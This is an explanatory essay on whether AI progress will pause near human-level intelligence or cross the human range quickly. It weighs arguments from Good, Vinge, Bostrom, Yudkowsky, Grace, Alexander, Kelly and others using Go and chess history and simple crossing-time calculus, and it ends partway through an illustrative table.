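# Human-level AI as a stage: whether machine intelligence will pause near the human level or pass through it quickly

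## What "human-level AI" means and what is in dispute

Human-level artificial intelligence is AI that performs about as well as people do. Forecasters disagree about what will happen once machines reach that level. One camp holds that human minds, from the dullest to the most gifted, span only a small part of the range of possible minds. On that view, AI will be near the human level only briefly before surpassing it. The other camp expects machines to outperform some people and trail others for years or decades, or expects progress to slow or stop near the human level.

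The history of computer Go can support both camps. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), Scott Alexander wrote that Go programs took about twenty years to go from below the level of children playing under a heavy handicap to above every human player. They took six months to go from never having won a game against a professional to overwhelming champion. Both figures are correct, but the first measures progress from the level of handicapped children and the second from the level of professionals.

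### The terms

The human range on a task is the span from a weak human performer to the best one, and the term can also be applied to general ability. Crossing time is the time AI takes to go from the bottom of the range to the top. AI is superhuman at a task once it is better than the best human, as calculators have long been at arithmetic. A human-equivalent stage is a period in which the best AI systems are within the human range overall. A plateau is a stop or a lasting slowdown in progress, so a program that improves a little every year for forty years is crossing slowly but has not reached a plateau.

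In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at nearly everything, from social skills and wisdom to creative work in science. His definition excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are much worse than a single brain at others, such as holding a conversation in real time. The word now covers AI that is far better than the best humans, or large groups of them, at nearly all cognitive tasks.

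"Human-level" is the least precise of these terms, because writers have defined it very differently. The inventor Ray Kurzweil included musical and artistic aptitude, moving through the physical world and responding to emotion in his Time magazine article *Will My PC Be Smarter Than I Am?* (2000). The roboticist Rodney Brooks listed four abilities a generally intelligent machine would need in *The Singularity* (2008), a special report on runaway machine intelligence in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old.

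The standard for human-level AI also shifts as machines improve. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people redefine "real intelligence" whenever machines gain an ability that once seemed uniquely human. If the standard keeps rising this way, machines will never fully reach it, however capable they become. A claim about human-level AI therefore has to specify which humans and which tasks it refers to, and probably at what cost. Katja Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, pointed out that a machine able to match a person at any cost could plausibly arrive years before one that does so for the cost of a human.

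### Two senses of anthropomorphism

Critics often call "human-level AI" an anthropomorphic idea, and the word has two meanings that are easy to run together.

In the familiar sense, people anthropomorphize a machine when they credit it with human traits. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a Life magazine report on a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, is a good example. Darrach calls the robot "he" throughout and describes it as having a face, a memory and an ego. He got gooseflesh when he came to believe that the robot was thinking the same thing he was.

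People also anthropomorphize when they measure all minds on the scale of human ability, from slow learner to genius. On that scale, the differences between people look enormous, and anything beyond genius looks remote. Someone who doesn't think of robots as people can still reason this way. The dispute over human-level AI is about this scale, so it would remain even if everyone stopped attributing feelings to robots.

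In his 2011 essay *Plenty of Room Above Us*, Luke Muehlhauser asked why AIs in films so often have roughly human intelligence. His answer was partly that people fail to see non-humans as non-human, and partly that writers find it hard to invent characters smarter than themselves. He argued that human ability is the level evolution happened to reach under constraints such as the slow firing of neurons and the size of skull that fits through a birth canal, and "not a natural plateau". Machines are free of those constraints, so the limits on human brains give no reason to expect machines to stop at the human level, nor do they indicate how fast machines will pass it.

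Measuring machines against people makes sense for some purposes, such as deciding whether to buy software or hire a clerk. But it is a mistake to infer how AI will progress between two levels of human ability solely from where those levels fall on a scale.

### The claim from Good to Kurzweil

The statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. His argument starts with a machine that already surpasses every human, so it leaves open how long machines would take to pass through the human range, although later writers often quote it as support for a short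 human-level stage.

Five years later, Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as expecting, within three to eight years, a machine with the general intelligence of an average person, one that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. The machine would then educate itself, reach "genius level" in a few months and have incalculable powers a few months after that. Other researchers told Darrach that the timetable was somewhat wishful, and many of them asked for fifteen years. Even that proved far too short. The delay counts against Minsky's forecast of when the machine would arrive, but it does not refute his separate forecast that the machine would go from average to genius in a few months.

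The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) wrote in *Technological Singularity* that if people can create human equivalence in a machine at all, there is "little doubt that more intelligent beings can be constructed shortly thereafter". In a 2008 essay for IEEE Spectrum, he said the best answer to whether computers will ever be as smart as humans is probably "Yes, but only briefly." He thought the change might take hours. In a passage of that essay excerpted by Gizmodo, he based this partly on the speed of malicious software such as the Slammer worm and partly on an analogy with early humans, who could change their surroundings orders of magnitude faster than other animals could. Neither is a measurement of machines moving through the human range, and the worm did not get smarter as it spread.

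Bostrom gave a fuller set of reasons to expect AI to pass through the human level quickly. Human-level AIs would help build better AIs, a feedback loop that later became the center of the debate. Funding would jump, because each improvement would be worth more. Hardware would also keep getting faster. If processor speed doubles every eighteen months, a human-level program would run about ten times as fast after five years with no change to its software. And a new AI could copy a skilled AI's abilities without repeating its training.

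These reasons support different conclusions. Faster hardware gives what Bostrom called "weak superintelligence", a mind with roughly human abilities that runs at higher speed. Vinge doubted how much speed alone would achieve, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. Kurzweil relied on copying when he wrote that a computer that reaches human intelligence "will necessarily soar past it". A person who learns French cannot download it into someone else, but a computer could pass a skill at once to billions of others. This is a strong argument that machines would have a wider range of skills than any person, since one machine could hold the skills of many specialists. It is a weaker argument that they would keep getting better at any one skill. "Necessarily" is too strong, because copying the best machine mathematician only gives you many equally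 good ones, and someone or something still has to make a better one.

Other contributors to the same IEEE Spectrum report disagreed with Vinge. Brooks expected machines to become more intelligent generation by generation, and called the singularity "a period, not an event". Jeff Hawkins, who founded the computer company Palm, expected machines to surpass human intelligence, perhaps quickly, but did not expect the runaway growth of Good's intelligence explosion to follow. He argued that exponential growth uses up resources exponentially and that intelligence depends largely on experience and training.

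### Width, speed and time

A little calculus keeps these positions apart. Let x be ability on some scale, with the bottom of the human range at a and the top at b. Let v(x) be the speed, in units per year, at which the best AI systems are improving when their ability is x. A small step dx then takes dx/v(x) years, and adding up the steps gives the crossing time:

T = ∫ dx / v(x), taken from x = a to x = b.

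If the speed is constant, this is just width divided by speed: T = (b − a)/v.

Chess is a convenient example because Elo ratings give skill a numerical scale. The gap between two players' ratings gives the expected result of a game, and a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of about ten to one. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, found that chess programs took about four decades to go from beginner level to the level of world champion Garry Kasparov. She roughly estimated that human players span about 2,000 points, which implies an average gain of 50 points a year. She also reported that chess programs gain 30 to 60 points with each doubling of hardware. At one doubling every eighteen months, that is 20 to 40 points a year, so hardware alone would have taken 50 to 100 years. If these rough figures are right, better software or faster doublings must have supplied the rest.

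The same progress looks much more sudden when skill is measured by the odds of beating the beginner at the bottom of the human range instead of in Elo points. Every 400 Elo points multiplies these odds by ten, so the human range runs from 1 to 100,000. Its halfway mark, 50,000, is only about 120 Elo points below the champion. A program that gains a steady 50 Elo points a year takes forty years to cross the range, spending more than 37 years in the lower half and about two and a half in the upper half. On a chart of these odds, the program stays near the bottom for decades and then rises steeply past the best human.

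This holds for any scale that ranks performances in the same order. If the new scale is y = g(x), with g smooth and increasing, then a step on it is dy = g′(x)dx and the speed on it is g′(x)v(x). Dividing the step by the speed cancels g′(x), so stretching or squeezing the scale changes the width of the human range but not T.

Calling the human range "narrow" means nothing without a unit of measurement. Suppose AI took twenty years to climb from the level of a mouse to that of a weak human performer, and the human range is a tenth as wide as that on the same scale. AI would then cross the human range in two years if it kept improving at the same speed, but the assumption about speed needs its own evidence. The best-known case for a short crossing, a diagram by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that places all human minds in a small part of a line, depends on claims about both the width of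 the range and the speed of progress.

T depends on the choice of endpoints but not on the choice of scale. Raising a from a child's level at Go to a professional's reduced T from twenty years to six months.

### How the stage could be long

Under this formula, the crossing time T can be long for two reasons. The range may be wide when measured in units in which AI advances steadily, or progress may slow somewhere inside the range. Even a slowdown over a small part of the range can make the crossing much longer. If the range is 100 units and AI advances 50 units a year, the crossing takes two years. If the speed drops to 2 units a year over one tenth of the range, that tenth takes 5 years and the rest takes 1.8, for a total of 6.8 years. In the strictest form of plateau, the speed falls to zero and stays there, so T has no finite value.

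A human-equivalent stage can also be long when each crossing is short, because the formula describes one ability at a time. Suppose AI takes two years to cross the human range in each of ten abilities, and a new crossing starts every three years. The first begins in year 0 and the last ends in year 29. For most of that time, AI is above the human range in some abilities and below it in others, which researchers call jaggedness. Whether this period counts as a human-equivalent stage depends on how one combines the ten abilities into an overall level. Grace made a related point about slower crossings. She argued that if many narrow skills each move gradually through the human range at different times, general performance probably would not change much faster than the individual skills do.

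### Room above, time across, and stopping

Arguments about human-level AI often mix up three questions: how far AI could surpass the best humans, how long it would take to pass through the human level, and whether progress will stop near that level. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), Kaj Sotala separated the first two, asking how much more capable than humans AI can become and how much time and resources it would need to get there.

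In the formula, T does not depend on the room above b, though that room may be very large. Muehlhauser noted that human nerve fibers carry signals at 75 meters per second or slower, and that a machine can transmit them about four million times faster. Chess had plenty of room above Kasparov, and programs still took four decades to reach his level. In tic-tac-toe, any attentive adult can play perfectly, so there is no room above the best humans, yet a simple program matches them at once.

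Sotala applied the same distinction to some writers' argument that the world is too unpredictable for extra intelligence to be of much use past a certain point. The argument compares this to the way small errors in the initial measurements ruin a long-range weather forecast. Sotala accepted that such limits exist, but replied that this does not mean humans are anywhere near them, or that moving from subhuman to superhuman ability would take long.

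Progress can also stop for reasons unrelated to how much improvement is still possible. Vinge suggested in 1993 that if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the hardware of that time might be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. He thought hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the design work needed for further improvement. In that case, machines would have stayed well below the human level.

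People might also decide to stop. Bostrom's remark that "nowhere on the path is there any natural stopping point" is about economic and military incentives rather than intelligence itself. He expected those incentives to overpower any resistance until AI reached human equivalence. Beyond that point he was less sure, and allowed that strong political forces might oppose further development, though he thought a ban would be hard to agree on and enforce. If a ban did hold, AI could remain within the human range for a long time even though nothing in the technology kept it there.

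## The argument that the human range of intelligence is narrow

Eliezer Yudkowsky's diagram appears in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. In lectures he often drew a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other, and he called this view of intelligence parochial. People deal socially only with other people, so every mind they meet falls between those two points, and they come to mistake that range for the whole scale of intelligence.

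Yudkowsky's own line starts with a mouse, followed by a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein, all near the left, and continues far to the right. He put the idiot close to Einstein because their brains are so alike. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Einstein may have had minor genetic differences, which Yudkowsky compared to engine tweaks, but the "brain-design-distance" between the two men is far smaller than the distance between the idiot and a chimp.

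The list of shared parts is weak evidence, since a mouse also has a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Yudkowsky (2006) gave a better reason in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. If a complex trait needs ten genes, and each is present in half the population, only one individual in 1,024 will have all ten. A gene that helps only in combination with the other nine gives almost no advantage until they are common, so natural selection can't build complicated machinery in just part of a sexually reproducing species. One robin may have smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. If this is right, the most and least intelligent people have the same complex machinery in their brains, and the inherited differences between them are comparatively simple.

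Getting from there to a forecast about AI takes more steps:

1. The everyday scale covers only human minds, so it is a poor guide to the whole range of intelligence.
2. Human brains differ very little from one another in design, and much less than they differ from a chimpanzee's.
3. On a scale of brain design, the human range is therefore short.
4. AI developers need roughly the same amount of work to cover a given distance anywhere on that scale.
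5. AI will therefore cross the human range in a short time.

Yudkowsky's essay contains the first three steps but doesn't estimate how long AI would take to cross the human range. Other writers often supply the rest, as Scott Alexander did in his Slate Star Codex essay when he explained why the diagram had once convinced him. He wrote that if AI reached the mouse level in 2020 and the chimp level in 2030, then for all we know it could match an average person on January 1, 2040, and Einstein the next day.

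### Hofstadter's disagreement

Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at the 2006 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, and told Yudkowsky that Einstein "should be way off on the right." Yudkowsky wrote in *My Childhood Role Model* that he was speechless, and he attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap. He had read at twelve about Jupiter Brains, computers the size of a planet, and he expected to find them at the right end of a scale of intelligence. He admitted that reasoning from science fiction is a fallacy, but he thought the habit of imagining such things was useful.

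Yudkowsky also passed on an observation by Carl Shulman about how some academics seem to picture intelligence when they discuss transhumanism, the enhancement of people beyond present human limits. They space the mouse, the chimp, the idiot, the average human and the college professor evenly along a scale, and then put the transhuman *below* Einstein. Yudkowsky's criticism is fair, because this scale leaves almost no room for a mind better than the best human one.

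But Hofstadter could accept that there is plenty of room beyond Einstein and still want to move Einstein to the right. The essay doesn't give his reasons. Perhaps he was thinking of what a mind can do, and Yudkowsky of how it is built. Einstein could solve problems in physics that the village idiot couldn't understand, so a scale of achievement would put them far apart even if their brains were almost identical. Neither drawing has units, and the two men may not have disagreed about any fact.

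### Bostrom's train

The best-known image of AI passing quickly through the human level is in the first chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which compares AI progress to a railway journey. Human-level machine intelligence is one stop, and superhuman intelligence is the next, "just a short distance farther along the tracks." Bostrom writes that the train "might not pause or even decelerate at Humanville Station" and will probably "swoosh right by."

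The image combines a claim about width, that the next station is close, with a claim about speed, that the train won't slow down. Bostrom gives no evidence for either at that point in the book. He goes on to Good's intelligence explosion, which starts from a machine that has already surpassed every human.

Bostrom used the image again in his 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, this time adding Yudkowsky's characters. He described AI reaching the level of a mouse after many years of hard work, a chimp after many more, and the village idiot after more still. "And a few moments later, we are beyond Ed Witten," he said, referring to the theoretical physicist.

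Earlier in the same talk, Bostrom had compared Witten with Kanzi, an ape who mastered 200 lexical tokens. He said their brains are basically the same. Witten's is a little larger and may have a few tricks in its wiring, but he argued that the differences can't be very complicated because only 250,000 generations separate the two from their last common ancestor.

These two parts of the talk fit together badly. If the differences between Kanzi and Witten are relatively minor, a short distance in brain design can still cost AI developers years of what Bostrom called "really, really hard work", since that is what he expected between the chimp and the village idiot. He could answer that the idiot and Witten are closer still, which is surely true. But he would then need some way of turning small differences between brains into years of engineering, and his own example suggests that small differences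 are sometimes expensive. (If apes mainly lack language, as some researchers think, this one was very expensive indeed.)

### Broken rocket cars

In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Katja Grace (2015) disputes the inference that because human brains are similar, it should be easy to engineer AI from the bottom of the human range to the top. Grace sets out the full argument, in which AI is "superhuman before you notice it's nearly human", and then says that "this whole line of reasoning is wrong".

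She grants that human brains are very similar, but argues that the smartest people could have better copies of the same brain design rather than better designs. Suppose a yard is full of rocket cars that look alike, but some can go a few hundred miles per hour and others barely move. Someone building a car slightly slower than the slowest of them would be wrong to infer from the cars' similarity that, once the new car reaches two miles per hour, it will soon go hundreds.

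The mistake is easy to see once you know that the slow rocket cars have broken fuel tanks. A slow rocket car contains nearly all the design work that went into a fast one, while your car contains none of it. Grace describes the difference between fixing the rocket car and making your car as fast as "an afternoon of tinkering vs. two centuries." Similarly, the fact that some severely impaired people have brains much like a genius's is no reason for optimism about a severely impaired robot.

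She also offers a reductio. Human impairment has no lower limit, since some humans are dead, and a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one. If AI crossed quickly between the performance levels of similarly designed brains, it should have gone quickly from the level of the dead to the level of the living. AI passed "dead-human-level" years ago, and this didn't happen. A defender of the diagram might reply that a corpse doesn't belong on a scale of working minds. That seems reasonable, but a defender who says this concedes her point that performance depends on the condition of a brain as well as its design.

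#### Mutation and selection

Grace then explains why people would differ in intelligence even if it were extremely hard to improve on the human brain. Each generation brings new harmful mutations, and natural selection gradually removes them. In the simplest textbook model, these two processes balance when a mutation's frequency is about u/s, where u is the rate at which it arises per generation and s is the fraction by which it reduces its carriers' number of offspring. If u is one in 100,000 and s is 1 percent, about one copy of the gene in a thousand is defective. Many genes affect the brain, so everyone carries some defects and some people carry more than others.

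u/s does not measure how hard it would be for an engineer to design a better brain, so the spread of ability would look the same whether improvement was easy or nearly impossible. Grace allows one exception. The spread would be some evidence about this difficulty if the harm done by a typical mutation were closely related to how hard it is to design a slightly smarter human.

Grace claims only that human variation has limited weight as evidence. Suppose mutations alone had a probability p of producing the spread we see, however hard it is to improve intelligence. Observing the spread could then multiply the odds that improvement is easy rather than hard by at most 1/p. If p is one half, the odds can at most double. Grace thinks p "shouldn't be very low" unless we learn more about where the variation comes from.

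I have found no good reply to this that defends the argument as usually stated. Yudkowsky's ten-gene calculation even supports Grace's point, because if selection gives everyone the same complex machinery, faults in that machinery are an obvious candidate to explain the remaining differences between people.

Her objection does not show that the crossing will be slow, however. An AI system can also be a poor copy of a good design. If it has a bug, has had too little training, or runs on too small a computer, an easy fix could improve it a lot. We can't determine by measuring human brains whether a particular weak AI is like a rocket car with a broken tank or a homemade car that has never gone faster than walking pace. We would have to study that AI.

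### How wide the range is on actual tasks

AI Impacts, the research group for which Grace was writing, distinguishes performance from development effort in its page *The range of human intelligence*. It treats performance as a rough, intuitive spectrum and development effort as the difficulty of building a machine that reaches a given point on that spectrum. It concludes that the human range of performance is large compared with the space below it.

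Some of its evidence comes from skilled work. In a 1957 study of research laboratories, William Shockley found that the most productive scientists often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive, who were the largest group. Programmers supposedly differ by a similar factor, though AI Impacts notes that people dispute this. In one year of the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100. All these people were good enough to work in the field or enter the contest, so the range across the whole population should be wider.

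The fastest runners are about twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 meters and about four times as fast over a mile, although their bodies have nearly identical designs. AI Impacts takes this as weak evidence that human mental ability also varies widely.

The group infers from the large multiples in skilled work that the distance from mediocre to genius may be many times the distance from nothing to mediocre. If a mediocre scientist produces one paper and a great one produces ten, the mediocre scientist is nine papers below the great one and one paper above nothing. But this depends on measuring distance as a difference in the number of papers. Measured as a ratio, the great scientist produces ten times as many papers as the mediocre one, while a mouse, which produces none, is infinitely far below both.

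How wide the human range looks depends just as much on the choice of task. In one group of very able young mathematicians, a third score zero on the Putnam, so the test can't distinguish them from chimpanzees. On a test of ordinary conversation, nearly every adult would pass and every chimpanzee would fail, so the human range would look tiny. People who think the range is narrow tend to picture abilities all humans share, and those who think it is wide tend to picture physics or chess. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum?* argued that a single number for intelligence is somewhat useful among humans, because they vary within a restricted range and their abilities are correlated, but much less useful for other kinds of mind.

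AI Impacts is unsure how common these large multiples are, and how much of them comes from general ability rather than learning, other personal qualities or a mixture of separate skills. Its evidence makes it hard to maintain that the range of human performance is narrow on every task that matters, but it does not show how wide the range of general intelligence is.

### Alexander's explanations

In 2017 Alexander still found Yudkowsky's reasoning forceful, but Grace's data showed that programs had taken decades to cross the human range in chess and other fields. His Slate Star Codex essay considers several ways to reconcile the two.

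He starts with Grace's own explanation, which he calls mutational load. He usually likes such accounts, but thinks this one leaves too much unexplained. Harmful mutations may well be why people differ in intelligence. But the difference between a mouse and an average person still seems immeasurably greater than the difference between an average person and Einstein, so he asks why machines should take so long to cross the smaller one.

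Alexander next suggests that human brains may be built for things other than chess or arithmetic. A brain solves hard problems of motion in milliseconds to catch a ball, yet most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. He imagines a girl with a $5,000 gaming computer that her parents have locked so that it only runs Minecraft. When she needs a calculator, she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it manages a couple of operations per second. Weak chess players may be using their brains in a similarly indirect way, while masters use much more of the underlying power. The worst human players would then play almost as badly as possible, and the human range in chess would cover nearly the whole scale.

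This is plausible for chess and arithmetic. Alexander doubts it because of driving, which relies on recognizing objects and coordinating movement, both of which brains evolved to do well. In 2017 he had the impression that self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst and best human drivers. If so, the human range is wide even on a task that suits the brain.

Driving also suggested that the explanation might be uneven sub-abilities. He thought self-driving cars were already better than people at judging distances and reacting quickly, but worse at coping with ice or an animal running into the road. Their overall performance might fall inside the human range even if no single ability stayed there long. Chess had shown something similar, since human players kept some advantages over computers long after IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

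Alexander was sure there was some truth in this, but it surprised him that performance far above and far below the human level should average out to human so often. I think a reader called alexsloat gave most of the answer in the comments on the Slate Star Codex essay, in reply to a related question. People only hold contests between humans and computers where both have a chance of winning, so nobody holds one for compiling spreadsheets or for political glad-handing. The well-documented cases therefore overrepresent tasks on which machines and people were roughly matched.

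#### A very wide human range

His last explanation is that the diagram is wrong and the human range is immense. He imagines a "Zoological IQ" on which mice score 10, chimps 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Mutations can spread people over a wide range because someone can be much less intelligent than Einstein and still far more intelligent than a chimp. With these invented numbers, a project that starts from zero and reaches the chimp level in five years gains 4 points a year. At that pace it needs another seven and a half years to reach the village idiot, and 37 and a half more to reach Einstein.

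Alexander looked for real measurements to replace the invented ones. The encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with its body size, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimps and 7.5 for humans. He was right to be unsure how to read these figures, because the step from mouse to chimp is larger than the step from chimp to human as a ratio (a factor of five against three) but smaller as a difference (2 units against 5). The figures also don't show how much individual people vary, since there is only one for all humans.

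Brain volume in a sample of 46 adult European-American men ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimeters, a spread of 450. Chimp brains measure 275 to 500, or 550 to 775 less than the smallest brain in that sample. Alexander considers the spread among the men about equal to the gap between them and chimps, after adjusting somewhat for chimps' smaller bodies. Without that adjustment, the human spread is 58 to 82 percent of the gap, still far more than the diagram suggests.

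Alexander offers this as a very weak proxy, and he is right, since the man with the largest brain in the sample was probably not the most intelligent. He adds that most harmful mutations would make a brain less efficient without making it smaller, so volume probably understates how much people differ in intelligence. That may be so, but he doesn't estimate by how much, and he concludes that his only objection to a very wide range is a feeling that it can't be true.

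A wide human range could imply either slow or fast progress in AI. If progress is linear, AI will take a long time to cross the range in areas such as scientific planning and political judgment, as it did in chess. But a wide range would also mean that evolution raised intelligence enormously in a short time, which suggests that intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design exists. Alexander compared this to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but which its makers could then enlarge by adding more hydrogen. He noted that AI in 2017 didn't behave this way, since improving a chess engine or a self-driving car still took a lot of work.

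### What a bigger brain is worth at chess

Grace had made a rough calculation about scaling two years earlier, in her article on the slow progress of chess programs. Grace wanted to know whether human thinking gains more from extra hardware than chess algorithms do. She estimated what doubling the size of a human brain would be worth in Elo points:

- The standard deviation of human brain size is about 10 percent of the average, so on a logarithmic scale a doubling is about 7 standard deviations.
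- Brain size has a correlation of roughly 1/3 with intelligence, so 7 standard deviations of size go with about 2 of intelligence.
- Human chess ability spans about 2,000 Elo points, or some 7 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 300 points.
- If one standard deviation of intelligence is worth half a standard deviation of chess ability, 2 standard deviations of intelligence are worth about 300 points.

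Chess programs gained only 30 to 60 points per doubling of hardware, so on this estimate brains gain five to ten times as much per doubling. If hardware doubled every eighteen months, a system that scaled like a brain would cross the human range on hardware alone in about 10 years, instead of the 50 to 100 that chess programs would have needed.

The estimate is fragile. Grace calls each of the correlations problematic, though suggestive. The last step is especially imprecise. She describes intelligence as responsible for half of the variation in chess performance, and if she means half the statistical variance, the estimate is nearer 400 points than 300. A more serious problem is that nobody has a brain 7 standard deviations larger than average, so the calculation extends a pattern among ordinary people far beyond the observed range.

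Harmful mutations might make a brain both smaller and less efficient. Brain size would then correlate with intelligence partly because the same mutations affect both, and adding tissue to a healthy brain would help less than Grace's figure implies. Grace raises this objection to the narrow-range argument, but it applies to her calculation too. Researchers could in principle resolve it by finding out how much of the correlation is causal. AI Impacts makes the general point that variation among people becomes informative once we know its source. If people became much smarter by spending more energy on thinking, for example, that would be evidence that scaling up a mind has large effects.

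Even if the figure of 300 points were sound, it would apply only to AI that scales the way brains do, and it would matter only if hardware is important relative to software. Grace called both conditions open questions. Unlike the similarity between Einstein's brain and the village idiot's, her estimate is at least the right sort of evidence for a fast crossing, because it concerns how much ability a given improvement adds.

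### Room above Einstein

*My Childhood Role Model* is more convincing when it argues that there is room for intelligence above Einstein's. Yudkowsky wrote that humans are adapted to chase deer and then argue for a larger share of the meat. A human brain has trillions of synapses, yet it needs its full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers. He compared Einstein's doing physics with such a brain to building the fastest car ever made entirely out of Jello. This supports Muehlhauser's point in *Plenty of Room Above Us* that human ability is not a natural plateau.

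Grace's rocket cars give no reason to think otherwise. If the smartest people are those whose brains have the fewest faults, they show how well one design works with few faults, and engineers are free to use another. Even the human design may allow much greater intelligence. Alexander cites a calculation by the physicist Stephen Hsu that genetic engineering, taken to its logical conclusion, could produce people a hundred standard deviations above average in intelligence. Alexander says this sounds absurd, and it does extrapolate wildly, but a small fraction of that gain would be enough to surpass everyone who has ever lived.

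None of this shows how long AI would take to get from the village idiot to Einstein. Alexander used the same facts about human brains to describe a crossing of one day and, with his invented Zoological IQ, one of 37 and a half years. Yudkowsky said in 2025 that he had underestimated the distance between the village idiot and Einstein, which is consistent with his claims about the space beyond Einstein.

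## Why matching humans is not a single point

The argument over Yudkowsky's diagram is mostly about how far apart to place the minds on its line, but some critics object to the line itself. They call "human-level AI" anthropomorphic because it assumes a single scale of intelligence on which machines rise past people. If intelligence consists of many abilities that don't improve together, a machine can be better than people at some things and worse at others, and there may be no moment when it matches them.

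### The ladder

The writer Kevin Kelly made this objection in 2017 in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his website The Technium. He says that most technical people picture intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness in decibels, with a small animal at the low end and a genius at the high end. Picturing it this way makes it easy to imagine raising a machine's intelligence along the same scale.

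Kelly compares this to the mistaken idea of evolution as a ladder from fish to reptiles, mammals and then people. Every living species has the same three billion years of successful reproduction behind it, so bacteria are as evolved as we are. He thinks ranking minds is just as unscientific, and he knows of no evidence that animals as different as parrots, octopuses, whales and gorillas can be put in a correct order. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, far beyond any human's ability, but is unintelligent in other ways. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept, and expects AI to become "extra-human" rather than superhuman.

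Kelly's conclusion is too strong. If one mind does better than another at everything, it is smarter on any reasonable definition, however many abilities there are. Having many abilities only means that some pairs of minds have no clear ranking, and the more closely the abilities are correlated, the fewer such pairs there are. Suppose two minds differ in five independent abilities, and each is equally likely to be ahead in any of them. The chance that one of them is ahead in all five is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 16. With twenty abilities it is about 1 in 500,000. But if the abilities always rise and fall together, one mind is certain to be ahead in all of them, so minds can be ranked on a single scale. Kelly therefore needs evidence about how closely abilities are correlated, and a list of animals provides only a little.

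He also argues that every design involves trade-offs, so a general-purpose mind can't match specialized ones at their own jobs. He points out that after two centuries of industry, no single machine beats an average person at everything physical. But a superhuman AI would only have to beat people, who face trade-offs too, not specialized machines. It could also use a calculator or a chess program whenever that worked better.

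### Savant AI and strange intelligence

The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the term "savant systems" for AI that far exceeds people in some abilities and falls far below them in others. She applies it to chatbots such as ChatGPT, which are much more general than a chess program but have struggled with tasks as basic as counting.

Forecasters often expect narrow AI to come first, then AI that behaves like a normal person on ordinary cognitive tasks, and then superintelligence. Schneider thinks AI could skip the middle step. Even if developers fixed a chatbot's many weaknesses, they would have to dumb down its best skills before it could pass for a normal person. People waiting for a humanlike machine as a sign that superintelligence is coming might therefore never see one.

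Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, develop her idea in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), where they call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and say it is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. There are a great many goals and environments, and no correct way to list or weigh them. One model could score an AI system's intelligence at 3.56, but there would always be an equally plausible model that gave a very different score.

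They also object that the "human-level" standard favors whatever our species happens to do well. People learn languages easily, but they reason poorly about abstract propositions and have very little working memory. They suggest that blaming an autonomous car for playing bad chess may be like a dolphin blaming us for our poor skills in the sea.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also answer several arguments for the linear view. One is that IQ tests already provide a single scale, on which language models can score above the human average. They seem right to reply that solving puzzles may go along with broader abilities in people, but a correlation found in one species doesn't necessarily hold in a machine.

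Another argument is that anything that goes from below the human level to above it must pass through it, just as every climber who reaches a summit passes the three-quarter mark. Critics of this argument accept that it would follow if intelligence had a scale, though the machine could take a very different path from ours and look nothing like a person when it passed the mark. But they deny that intelligence has a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

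Chilson and Schwitzgebel also discuss absurd mistakes, such as an image classifier taking a strawberry for a toy poodle. Such mistakes don't prove that a system has no real intelligence, though critics of AI often treat them as proof. They cite experiments in which classifiers fooled by altered images were responding consistently to features that people can't see. People also fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. Similarly, an excellent score on one kind of test doesn't establish broad ability.

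The argument is strongest against the idea of a single date for human-level AI. It doesn't rule out comparison, because Model X and Model Y can differ only on systems that are better in some ways and worse in others. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that some approaches allow an AI to be radically non-human and still compare it with people in reasoning, planning or learning.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will probably keep some advantages as long as machines have a different architecture. That prediction doesn't follow from intelligence having many dimensions, because if an ability keeps improving at a steady rate, it will eventually pass any fixed human level, however low it starts.

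### Five abilities, three dates

A made-up example shows how much the date of human-level AI can depend on how people combine abilities. On each of five abilities, a typical professional scores 0, a weak human performer −20 and the best human 20. AI gains 10 points a year on each ability, so it takes four years to cross the human range. The abilities differ only in the year when AI matches the typical professional.

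| Ability | Year AI reaches 0 | Score in year 12 | Score in year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0 | 120 | 300 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 80 | 260 |
| Programming | 9 | 30 | 210 |
| Visual perception | 17 | −50 | 130 |
| Manual dexterity | 30 | −180 | 0 |
| Average | 12 | 0 | 180 |

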